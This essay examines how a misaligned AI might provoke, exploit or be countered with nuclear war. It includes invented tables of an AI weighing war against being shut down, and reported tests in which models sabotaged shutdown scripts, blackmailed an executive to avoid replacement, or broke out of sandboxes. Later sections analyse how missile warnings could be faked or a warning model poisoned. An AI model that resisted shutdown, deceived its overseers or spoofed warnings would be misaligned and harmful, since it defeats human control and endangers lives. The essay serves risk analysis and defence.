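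### Comparing the chances with and without a war

An AI that chooses actions for their results would favour nuclear war only if it expected the war to improve its chance of achieving its aim.

- Chance without a war = chance that humans do not shut it down × chance that it then reaches its aim.
- Chance with a war = chance that enough power, hardware and labour survive × chance that it then reaches its aim.

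Every number in the table below is invented. In all four cases, the AI has a 50 per cent chance of reaching its aim if humans leave it running in peacetime. If it survives a war, the chance rises to 70 per cent because fewer people would be able to stop it.

| Invented case | Without a war | With a war | Better for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People run industry, and shutdown is fairly unlikely | 60% × 50% = 30% | 20% × 70% = 14% | No war |
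| Robots run most of industry | 60% × 50% = 30% | 60% × 70% = 42% | War |
| People run industry, and shutdown is almost certain | 5% × 50% = 2.5% | 20% × 70% = 14% | War |
| The same, but an attempt to start a war works only one time in ten, and humans shut the AI down if it fails | 5% × 50% = 2.5% | 10% × 14% = 1.4% | No war |

In the third case, the AI still depends on people and would probably not survive the war. War is its better option only because the alternative is so bad, so an AI facing shutdown could be dangerous long before factories can run without people. The fourth case shows how much the result depends on assuming that the AI can start a war at will. Good safeguards make an attempt to start a war less likely to succeed and less attractive to the AI.

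A misaligned AI might avoid war if it could make a deal with humanity. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies the bargaining model of war, which political scientists use to explain why most disputes between states end without fighting. If one side has a probability *p* of winning a war that destroys a fraction *d* of the resources both sides want, the war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) of those resources to that side. With an even chance of winning and a fifth of the resources destroyed, it is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the total. It is worth the same to the opponent, so both would do better with any division that gave each of them between 0.4 and 0.6.

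Deals fail when the two sides disagree about who would win. If each thought its own chance was 80 per cent, each would expect 0.64 from a war, and no division could give both sides that much. Goldstein thinks humans and AIs would be especially prone to such disagreements. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's benchmark score into a chance of military victory, there has never been a war between humans and AIs to learn from, and many people may not take an AI seriously as an opponent. An AI could also misjudge its own prospects, so it might not avoid a nuclear war that it would lose.

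Deals also fail when one side cannot trust the other to keep them. If AI keeps improving, humans will expect it to demand more later, which gives them a reason to act against it early and gives the AI a reason to act first. An off-switch creates the same problem, because an AI that accepted one would give up the power it needed to hold humans to the rest of the agreement.

Goldstein's model covers AI of roughly human-level power. A much stronger AI might lose so little in a war that it had no reason to bargain. He also doubts that the restraint states have shown with nuclear weapons would extend to conflicts with AI, since it depends partly on each side having something comparable to lose, and an AI may have no cities or civilians. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would observe the taboo against nuclear use for its own sake. Goldstein suggests that nuclear weapons may be no more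 threatening to AI than other weapons, but this is hard to reconcile with an AI's need for a working power grid.

### RAND's study of extinction

The best-known sceptical analysis is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that helped develop nuclear strategy during the Cold War. As Vermeer explains in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove it by considering three means: nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate. They considered only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try.

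Vermeer writes that even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave some people alive. Humans are too numerous and too spread out for the warheads to target everyone. Burning the most fuel-rich places on Earth would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few weapons to contaminate all usable farmland. Vermeer's team could not rule out extinction by disease or by extremely powerful greenhouse gases.

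According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the study examined three ways AI might lead to nuclear use. A government might deliberately put AI into the decision chain, an AI might gain unauthorised control, or an AI might deceive the people who decide. The deception could be "soft", such as messages that persuade leaders that a strike is necessary, or "hard", such as manipulated technical data.

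According to the RAND team, an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any means:

1. the objective of causing it;
2. the ability to integrate with key physical systems that computers control;
3. a way to keep itself running once nobody was left to maintain it;
4. enough skill at persuasion or deception to win people's help and stay hidden.

The team thinks an AI that lacked any one of these four would fail, but Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build one with all of them, perhaps by accident.

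The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on threats to human survival, criticised the RAND study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It mainly objects that an AI seeking power would not need to kill everyone, or even very many people. In 1940, German bombers brought about the surrender of the Netherlands by killing about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 per cent of the country's nine million people. Once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and at any speed. The group also objects that RAND had no good reason to assume that a superintelligent AI would limit itself to three methods that humans had already thought of.

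The Rotterdam example shows that conquest can require few deaths, but the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could occupy the country. An AI would need some equivalent, which again raises the question of whether it would have robots or human helpers. One commenter on the essay also defended RAND, arguing that it had deliberately chosen a narrow question and never meant to reassure anyone about nuclear war.

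That narrow standard matters when people cite the study as reassurance. Under it, a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would not count as extinction, because more than 800,000 people would survive. Vermeer says that a nuclear war started by AI would be "cataclysmic". The critics add that the full report treats deception and unauthorised control as serious risks, and that its only reason for not calling them existential is that a single nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. The RAND study also acknowledges that a smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster, and that nuclear strikes on surviving communities could complete an extinction that a disease had begun.

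The four requirements are also much stricter than those for a nuclear war. An AI that misled a president into launching would need some ability to deceive, but it would not need to want extinction or be able to maintain itself afterwards. It might not need access to physical systems either. A nuclear war could also start by accident, which Vermeer says is not possible for any of the extinction scenarios.

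### Nuclear weapons as a defence against AI

A government could use nuclear weapons against a misaligned AI even if the AI had no interest in them. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines this as one of three last resorts, alongside shutting down the internet and releasing specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue AI. Vermeer assumes that the AI is outside human control, has spread or soon will spread to computers around the world, and threatens people on a huge scale. The United States would explode nuclear warheads in space, where each would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can destroy electronics and power lines on the ground.

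Vermeer estimates that one detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Ordinary buildings would weaken the pulse, and a windowless building with metal walls would cut its field strength tenfold, so well-built data centres might survive. Vermeer thinks nobody could know how well the attack would work without carrying it out.

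Vermeer sets out four conditions for a nuclear electromagnetic pulse attack on an AI to make sense. The pulse would have to do enough damage, and the United States would need enough suitable weapons. The attack would have to hurt the AI more than the humans fighting it, who also need electricity, telephones and computers. Other nuclear states would have to refrain from retaliating, although without credible advance communication the launches would look exactly like a first strike. Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all four conditions would hold, particularly for a worldwide attack, and suggests that cutting the power to particular data centres would usually be better.

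He argues against the idea, and his analysis gives no sign that any government has adopted such a plan. Still, it describes how a president could decide to use nuclear weapons with accurate information and without anyone having tampered with a sensor or a network. The president would order the launches because the danger from the AI was real. A false report of such a danger might have the same effect, especially since it may be hard to tell who or what is behind a cyberattack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that in RAND exercises built around an AI uprising, the question of who was responsible shaped how participants wanted to respond.

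The possibility of such an attack also gives an AI a reason to stay hidden and avoid provoking anyone. But once humans have discovered it and are considering extreme measures, the AI is close to the third case in the table, where it has little left to lose.

### What tests of AI models show

Researchers have found models that broke instructions in pursuit of small aims, but none that planned a nuclear war. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American non-profit, gave models a series of maths problems and told them that the computer would shut down partway through. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs despite an instruction to allow it, and in 79 of 100 runs without that instruction.

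Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) placed 16 models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm. In one scenario, emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair, and many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he dropped the plan. Explicit instructions against such behaviour made it less common but did not stop it. In a more contrived scenario, most of the models cancelled an emergency alert that could have saved the executive's life.

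Newer models misbehave less on some tests. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened test enclosure in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked them.

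Some of this improvement may come from models recognising the tests. The UK AI Security Institute found that, in 96 per cent of cases, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently when it does not suspect one, so the lower figures are encouraging but not conclusive evidence of how it would act in real use.

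The tests provide even less evidence about large aims. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) notes that researchers who worry about AI taking over often study stand-ins for that danger in current systems. One such stand-in is sabotaging a shutdown script, which takes a few minutes in a situation researchers designed to tempt the model. It does not show that the model has any lasting plan for the world. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a thought experiment, not a test result, in which an AI in a nuclear command system appears to follow its safety procedures while its hidden reasoning tends towards a launch.

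The evidence therefore supports some of the four possible relations to nuclear war more than others. It gives little support to the idea that current models would start a nuclear war to remove humanity. The blackmail experiment is closer to using war as leverage, because the models made threats when they faced replacement, though only one man's reputation was at stake. The evidence most strongly supports war as a side effect, since a model that breaks rules to finish a task can cause harm nobody intended without having any further goal.

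## False alarms and deliberately corrupted warnings

An AI that wanted a president to order a launch could try to make a false attack appear on the warning screens. There is no public record of anyone doing this to a nuclear-armed state. But a broken chip, test software and radar echoes from the Moon have all caused false alarms, and declassified documents describe in some detail how the people on duty realised that no missiles were coming. Those accidents are the best evidence of what a deliberate deception would have to overcome.

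### Four ways a warning can be wrong

A false alarm occurs when a fault, a mistake or a natural event produces a report of an attack that is not happening. Nobody has designed the report to be convincing or hidden the evidence against it.

A corrupted warning is one that someone or something has deliberately tampered with, and its simplest form is falsified data. The deceiver might fool the sensor or change its readings on the way to the screen. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a formerly secret history by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, accepted that an enemy could "spoof" the radars that watched for missiles coming over the Arctic. It added that the enemy would risk losing the advantage of surprise, because American officers could treat the spoofing as a sign that an attack was on its way.

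A deceiver could instead tamper with the examples used to train a warning model to tell missiles from other things. The model would then misread accurate sensor data, perhaps only in rare circumstances that nobody had thought to test. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explains that satellites at the time recognised a launch by comparing its heat with the heat of Soviet missiles they had observed before. Changing those stored records might have had much the same effect, but an engineer could at least have read through them. A trained model stores what it has learned across millions of numbers, which nobody can check line by line.

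Suppressing the warning of a real attack would take away the president's chance to respond before the warheads landed. A deceiver might achieve the same result by causing so many false alarms that officers stopped believing the warnings. Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a secret memo to President Carter, that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause anyone to ignore a real alarm.

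### How often the American system raised an alarm

After a series of alarms in June 1980, the Armed Services Committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate. They counted the conferences that the command posts held at each level. The lowest was the missile display conference, among duty officers. The threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, and the missile attack conference would have added the president.

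| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conference, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conference | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conference | 0 | 0 |

Most of the routine conferences were not serious false alarms. The satellites had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also picked up other sources of heat in the air and on the ground, and officers held a conference even when engineers moved a sensor. The possible threats in the second row matter more. They arose on average once every five days in 1979 and once every two or three days in the first half of 1980.

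The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted five threat assessment conferences in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), rather than the senators' four, because it included one on 6 June 1980. But a White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that officers handled the incident at a level below a threat assessment conference, so the senators' count is probably right.

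Real objects caused two of the four alarms. On 3 October 1979 a radar on the American west coast picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, and the system reported a missile launched from a submarine. Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, got a phone call about it at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he told his boss that the call had made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes he had left. On 15 March 1980 Soviet forces fired four missiles from the Kuril Islands as a training exercise. Odom (1980) reported the next day, in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, that the area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

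Computers caused the other two. NORAD officials told Hart and Goldwater that a computer or communications link might send out false information two or three times a year, but this was an estimate because nobody had kept records before June 1980.

### Thule, October 1960

The warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, began operating on 30 September 1960. Five days later it reported a possible missile attack. It had picked up its own signals bouncing back from the Moon, and its filters could not yet reject them.

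Popular accounts describe this as a very close call. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) says that the radar's signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, and Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* says that NORAD went to its highest level of alert. In the best-known version, which Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* repeats, a NORAD commander named Slemon asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was. Slemon called off the alert when he heard that Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York.

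Wainstein and colleagues describe a much calmer event. The system never predicted where the supposed missiles would land, which it would have done for real ones, and both NORAD and Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, treated the alarm as false. They don't mention any movement of forces or say how long the event lasted. Khrushchev was in New York that week, so the story about him may be true, but the missing impact points are a better-documented sign that the alarm was false.

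### The simulated attack of 9 November 1979

In November 1979, NORAD was testing new warning software in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. According to the U.S. Space Force, the test used hundreds of artificial launch messages to simulate a third world war on a backup system that was supposed to be offline. On 9 November, some of that data got into the live warning system and appeared on screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon's war room.

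During the 1979 NORAD false alarm, screens showed 1,400 approaching missiles (the National Security Archive's figure), more than 200 of them from submarines. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, says the pattern matched an all-out attack meant to destroy command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Defense Secretary Brown told President Carter in a secret report that the NORAD crew could not immediately tell the alarm was false (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*).

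Officers at the other two command posts had direct feeds from some of the sensors, and within a minute they saw that something was wrong. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites had not detected any launches and the radars had no trace of the 200 submarine missiles. Brown wrote that a threat assessment conference dismissed the attack in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that the test data ran for three minutes and that NORAD took eight to conclude that no attack was under way. Either delay would leave little or no time for a decision in a real attack from nearby submarines, which would give a president about seven minutes at most.

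By then ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, without the president on board. Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces went on alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no nuclear unit had gone on higher alert. According to Gulf News, The New York Times reported a low-level alert at missile bases, while Kimball (2019) says that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown's version probably deserves the most weight. Although he had a department to defend, he was writing secretly, within two weeks of the incident, to a president who could have checked what he said.

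Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because nobody could explain how the simulation moved from the test into the live display. Four months later, NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, was still not sure whether a person, a computer or both had caused the failure, and NORAD later acknowledged that it couldn't reproduce it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but was refused for lack of funds. After the incident, the Air Force spent $16 million on a separate test centre.

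### The faulty chip of June 1980

The alarms of 1980 looked far less like a war. On 28 May, Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds while the screen at another command post showed 9,000. The only response was to start looking for the fault.

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later many more. Its staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines anyway. Brown explained in the Department of Defense memo that the command did this even when it knew the data were doubtful, because bombers have only a few minutes to escape an attack. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first false signal, the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, and a little later 220 that had supposedly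 already landed.

According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong, because none of the sensors had detected anything, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. But the conference lasted 32 minutes, longer than an intercontinental missile takes to arrive, and the bomber crews stood down a minute after it ended. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, and stayed up for several hours.

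The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared NORAD's messages to other command posts. NORAD tested its lines by continually sending these posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens got their data by a different route, so they showed no missiles, and NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other posts.

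Engineers then added a program to catch the error if it happened again. It happened again on the afternoon of 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, and the program missed it. Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed six, and the bomber crews started their engines once more. This alert lasted 17 minutes. Brown had found the events of November reassuring, but he now told Carter that his confidence in the computers had weakened further and that he considered the situation "very serious".

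A well-known story may date from this week. Robert Gates, a White House aide at the time and later defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, and then 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. He was a minute away from calling the president when Odom phoned again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dated the call to 9 November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits the hour and the numbers better. If it is correct, an alarm that duty officers recognised as false within minutes was nearly reported to the president as a real attack.

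### Petrov, the Norwegian rocket and Hawaii

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to advise his superiors, and ground radars could not yet have detected any missiles. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. The radars later detected no missiles, and investigators concluded that the system had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as the flames of rocket engines. Soviet forces are not known to have moved.

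Petrov's two main reasons were that he did not fully trust the new system and that an attack of five missiles made no sense to him. *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (Global Issues, 2019) quotes his reasoning that people who start a war "don't start it with only five missiles". The political situation offered no reassurance, because Soviet pilots had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier and relations with Washington were at one of their worst points of the Cold War.

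On 25 January 1995, a research rocket launched from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights looked on Russian radars like the start of an American attack. The radars were working properly, but the rocket looked like a weapon because the radar crews had never received the launch notice Norway issued weeks earlier. President Boris Yeltsin said that he had activated his nuclear command system in response, which would make this the only one of the six alarms known to have reached a head of state while it lasted. Within minutes, the crews could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

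The false alarm in Hawaii on 13 January 2018 came from the public warning system. During a shift change, a supervisor at the state's emergency agency started an unannounced drill by pretending to be an officer at US Pacific Command. The recording he played included the word "exercise" but also the words "this is not a drill", and an employee who thought the threat was real sent an alert to phones across the state telling people to take shelter from an incoming missile. North Korea had tested intercontinental missiles the year before, which made the alert easy for many people to believe. Pacific Command confirmed within a few minutes that there was no missile, and no nuclear forces are known to have responded. But the agency had no correction ready to send, and phones didn't receive one until 38 minutes after the alert.

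### Could a deceiver have removed the clues?

A deceiver could correct an implausible attack size more easily than any other clue that a warning is false. Petrov's five missiles and the shifting numbers of June 1980 looked wrong because nobody had designed the data to be convincing. In November 1979, the crew at NORAD could not dismiss the alarm on sight because software testers had deliberately made the data realistic. That alarm is the closest recorded case to a designed deception. A small attack can also be plausible. Russian officers took a single rocket seriously in 1995 because one missile exploding high above the country could have blinded their radars before a larger attack.

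The lack of a matching warning from other sensors is much harder to overcome. It exposed the simulation in about a minute, however realistic the data were, because the test had put false missiles into NORAD's computers without changing the data that satellites and radars sent directly to other command posts. A deceiver with the same access would have failed in the same way. The false warnings caused by the chip in June 1980 differed from one screen to another. To succeed, a deceiver would have to falsify several feeds and make them agree, or find a point that all of them passed through. How hard that is depends on how independent the sensors are.

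Political calm is different because the evidence for it lies mostly outside any warning system. Hacking such a system could not have changed the fact that Khrushchev was in New York. But a deceiver that could choose when to act could wait for a crisis. The two superpowers were at odds in 1983, and tension over North Korea helped make the Hawaii alert believable, so two of the six alarms came at tense times without anyone having planned it.

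It also helped that Petrov had reason to distrust his equipment, and the same may have been true of the officers watching the Thule radar in its first week. Nobody could create or remove such distrust overnight, but it would fade if a warning system worked perfectly for ten years, and engineers are always trying to build systems that reliable. In that respect, an AI-based system that made very few errors could be more dangerous than a bad one if it were used to deceive, because officers would be used to believing it.

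In 1980 Strategic Air Command phoned NORAD to check a missile warning, and in 2018 Hawaii phoned Pacific Command. Both times, someone with separate information said there were no incoming missiles. A deceiver would have to prevent such a call or impersonate the person who answered it.

### What the near misses prove

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war in June 1980. The electronics had failed, but people had assessed the data correctly and prevented any irreversible action, and in that sense the whole system had worked. Starting the bombers' engines was a sensible precaution, and many more steps were needed before anyone could send them to attack. Huessy cites the senators' report in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report Debunking the Claim that False Warnings*, a defence of land-based missiles, to reject the idea that these alarms nearly led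 to war.

Several facts support this view. None of the four American conferences in 1979 and 1980 led to the next level, at which the president would have joined. Command post staff also seem to have learned from the first false alarm, since fighters took off in November 1979 but not in June 1980. And officers assessed 147 possible threats in 18 months without a disaster. If each had carried even a one in twenty chance of ending in war, getting through all of them without one would have been almost impossible.

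Critics reply that a clean record proves less than it seems to, because nobody would be around to write the history if one of the alarms had ended in a large nuclear war. Most of the 147 alarms were probably easy to dismiss, so it makes sense to consider only the serious ones. If each of the six described above had carried a one in ten chance of war, there would still have been a 53 per cent chance (0.9⁶) of all six ending safely. Their safe outcomes therefore cannot show whether the system was very safe or rather dangerous.

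According to the National Security Archive's summary, Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued that officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape and avoided the larger question of why they had built a system in which such small things could raise an alarm. He also thought that a false alarm might have gone much worse if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Sagan found that an official reassurance was inaccurate too. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) told NATO allies that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert, but there had been no such alert.

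Some critics worked inside the government. Odom argued in autumn 1979 that the United States should not plan to launch its missiles on electronic warning because the warning systems were "just not good enough", as the National Security Archive (2019) reports. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, was disturbed by his colleagues' complacency about false alerts. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions", and found that the false reports had not stopped.

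The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Hart and Goldwater counted the many steps that remained before a launch. Sagan asked how reliably those steps would work under worse conditions, which one quiet week in June could not show. The safeguards seem to have been good at catching crude random faults in peacetime, but there is little evidence about how well they would handle subtler faults or a crisis.

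However, both sides' evidence comes from accidental errors, so it is of little use for judging the risk of deliberate deception. Unlike a faulty chip, an adversary can learn from the published inquiries how each error was detected, and can try again with more convincing data. An adversary could also bring about Sagan's coincidence deliberately. At the rate of 1979 and 1980, a half-hour false alarm had less than a one per cent chance of overlapping by accident with one of the 147 possible threats, but an adversary could wait for such a threat and then cause a false alarm.

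The repairs after 1980 would have made the warning system harder to deceive. NORAD installed a display of its own outgoing messages, changed the format of its line tests so they no longer resembled an attack, and kept voice lines to the other command posts permanently open. Under most conditions, Strategic Air Command's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before alerting the bombers. But engineers made most of these changes in response to faults that had already occurred. They also never reproduced the failure of November 1979, and Brown told Carter in July 1980 that the suspect chip would not fail again under test. Nothing suggests that anyone had tampered with either system, but investigators who cannot fully explain an accident might also struggle to recognise an attack disguised as one.

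Wainstein and colleagues' reassurance also depends on the deceiver needing surprise. A misaligned AI that wanted two states to fight would not need it, and even a forgery that officers discovered could help start a war if they blamed the rival government.

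## Confirming an attack with independent sensors

The simulated attack of 1979 looked real on NORAD's screens, but satellites and radars with direct lines to other command posts had detected nothing. After that false alarm and those of 1980, the Pentagon issued guidance favouring two independent sources that work on different physical principles, according to Hays. This approach, called dual phenomenology, is probably the strongest technical obstacle to faking an attack. It offers less protection if a single fault or deceiver could affect both sources.

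### Heat first, then an echo

The satellites can detect a missile only while its engines burn, in the first few minutes of its flight. The warheads then coast through space, where the radars pick up their echoes. As RAND explains, both kinds of sensor produce false alarms, so operators look for an event that resembles a launch on both. A single accident will rarely cause a false alarm on both. In 1983, sunlight on clouds looked like rocket engines to a Soviet satellite, but clouds don't return radar echoes like those of missiles. When a radar picked up echoes from the Moon in 1960, there was no rocket exhaust for a satellite to detect.

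Two sensors can also agree because both have detected a real rocket that is not part of an attack. The Norwegian research rocket of 1995 had a hot engine and a solid body, so a perfect satellite and a perfect radar would both have detected it. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, writes that an uneventful shift at an American warning base typically involves six to twenty missiles, while recent wars have sometimes involved hundreds in a day. (Peter Hayes, who directs the Nautilus Institute, is not the Peter Hays who wrote about modernising NC3.) War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* adds that tracking an incoming missile does not establish whether it is nuclear. Sensors that detect nuclear explosions, most of them on GPS satellites, could confirm this only after a warhead had exploded.

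In an attack by intercontinental missiles, a president has at most 22 minutes, and waiting for the radars would take about seven of them. A coastal radar might detect a submarine's missile sooner, but if that took even five minutes, the president would have only five more to save the silo missiles. Dual phenomenology also does not bind the president, who could order a launch before any radar had confirmed the attack.

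### Which states have both kinds of sensor

The United States has both satellites and radars to detect missiles, though not in every direction. It has closed two south-facing radars, in Texas and Georgia. Hays warns that this leaves the country more exposed to missiles from the southern oceans, and to weapons like the one China tested in 2021, which enters a partial orbit and can approach from the south. Officers might then have a satellite report and no radar able to confirm it. The 2011 Strategic Command instruction that Hayes analyses rates a sensor system "green" if it covers at least 75 per cent of the area a threat might come from, so a system with that rating could miss up to a quarter of the area.

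Russia also has satellites and radars, but their quality is in doubt. Forden, Podvig and Postol warned in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) that both networks were breaking down. Russia has since launched newer satellites, called Tundra. Podvig told Shipler (2022) that these appear able to spot launches while looking down at the Earth, but Postol disagrees with him about the state of the technology. A satellite without that ability can't detect a missile until it has climbed high enough to stand out against the blackness of space. Satellite quality matters because three of the four false alarms that PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* examines were exposed by satellites showing no attack.

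China has built large radars and infrared satellites, so it could require both to confirm an attack. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think it probably does not. Chinese military writers value fast reactions, and an analysis of 904 Chinese technical texts on AI found that the main worry was missing a real attack. Chinese researchers also want software to combine data from different sensors into a single assessment. Some do take false alarms seriously, and an article in the army's newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a reason not to automate retaliation.

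This evidence comes largely from published papers, which may contain little about secret operating rules. Even a specialist can overlook a public American rule. Hays wrote in January 2026 that the term "dual phenomenology" does not appear in unclassified US government documents, but it appears in the instruction that Hayes analyses, which the government released in 2018. Outsiders could therefore easily miss a secret Chinese rule. Richter and Tom acknowledge that they cannot be highly confident.

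Britain has one of the large radars in the American network, at Fylingdales in Yorkshire, and receives warnings from the United States. None of the other five nuclear states (France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) is known to have its own network of missile-warning satellites. A state that gets its satellite data from an ally can still compare two kinds of sensor, but it has to trust the ally's computers as well as its own.

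### How often two sensors would be wrong together

Suppose each of two sensors gives ten false alarms a year, each lasting ten minutes, and the alarms come at random, in a pattern called a Poisson process. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) use Poisson processes and diagrams of how faults combine to model the risk of a nuclear war that begins with a false alarm. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, had already built a probability model of the American warning system after six false alarms at NORAD between 1978 and 1980.

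Two alarms overlap if the second starts less than ten minutes before or after the first, which is a window of 20 minutes. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the expected number of overlaps is:

10 × 10 × (20 ÷ 525,600) ≈ 0.0038 a year, or one in about 260 years.

Most overlaps would still not look like an attack, because the satellite and the radar would also have to report missiles from the same place in the right order. But how often overlaps happen depends heavily on the number of alarms. If each sensor gave 78 a year, the number of possible threats NORAD's whole system recorded in 1979, there would be an overlap about once every four years.

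The calculation also assumes that the two sensors' alarms are independent. If 1 per cent of one sensor's ten alarms a year had a cause that also set off the other sensor, such as a software fault in shared equipment, there would be a joint false alarm about once every ten years rather than once every 260. The shared cause would account for more than 95 per cent of these joint alarms, but so few of each sensor's alarms that an engineer who studied the sensors separately might never notice it.

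These figures are invented, and nobody has published a measured rate of common-cause failure for a missile warning system. They do suggest that effort would be best spent on removing shared causes. Halving each sensor's alarms would cut chance overlaps by three quarters, but would only halve joint alarms from a shared cause.

The first calculation would not apply if a deceiver could reach both sensors, because the two alarms would not coincide by chance. Dual phenomenology would still make deception harder, because the satellites and radars have different operators, send different kinds of data and are thousands of miles apart. The deceiver would have to make their reports match as a missile appeared to move from one sensor's view into the other's. In *Prove It Before You Use It*, Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023) recognise a convincing false signal across several systems as a possible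 weakness even of their own proposal to let a president delay the decision.

### Why the choice of moment matters

Officers can use Bayes' rule to judge how much to believe a warning. The odds of an attack after the warning equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more likely the warning is if an attack is under way than if it is not.

The same sensor report can justify very different responses, depending on how likely an attack was beforehand. If a report is 1,000 times more likely during a real attack than when there is none, then on a quiet night, when the chance of an attack is one in a million, it raises that chance to only about one in a thousand. If the chance was already 1 per cent because of a crisis, the odds were 1 to 99, and multiplying them by 1,000 gives about 10 to 1, or 91 per cent.

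The table adds a second, equally reliable sensor. In the last column, anything that affects one sensor affects the other in the same way.

| Chance of an attack before the warning | After one sensor | After two independent sensors | After two sensors that always err together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.1% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 91% | 99.99% | 91% |

Officers who read the last column as the one before it would be far too confident, and the mistake would matter most on the quiet night.

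However, a prior chance of 1 per cent is very high. If officers thought a two-week crisis had a 10 per cent chance of ending in a nuclear attack, the chance that the attack would start in any particular half-hour would be only about 0.015 per cent. A report from one sensor would then raise that chance to about 13 per cent. Few people would do this calculation while a siren was sounding, and someone who had spent two weeks expecting war might well skip it.

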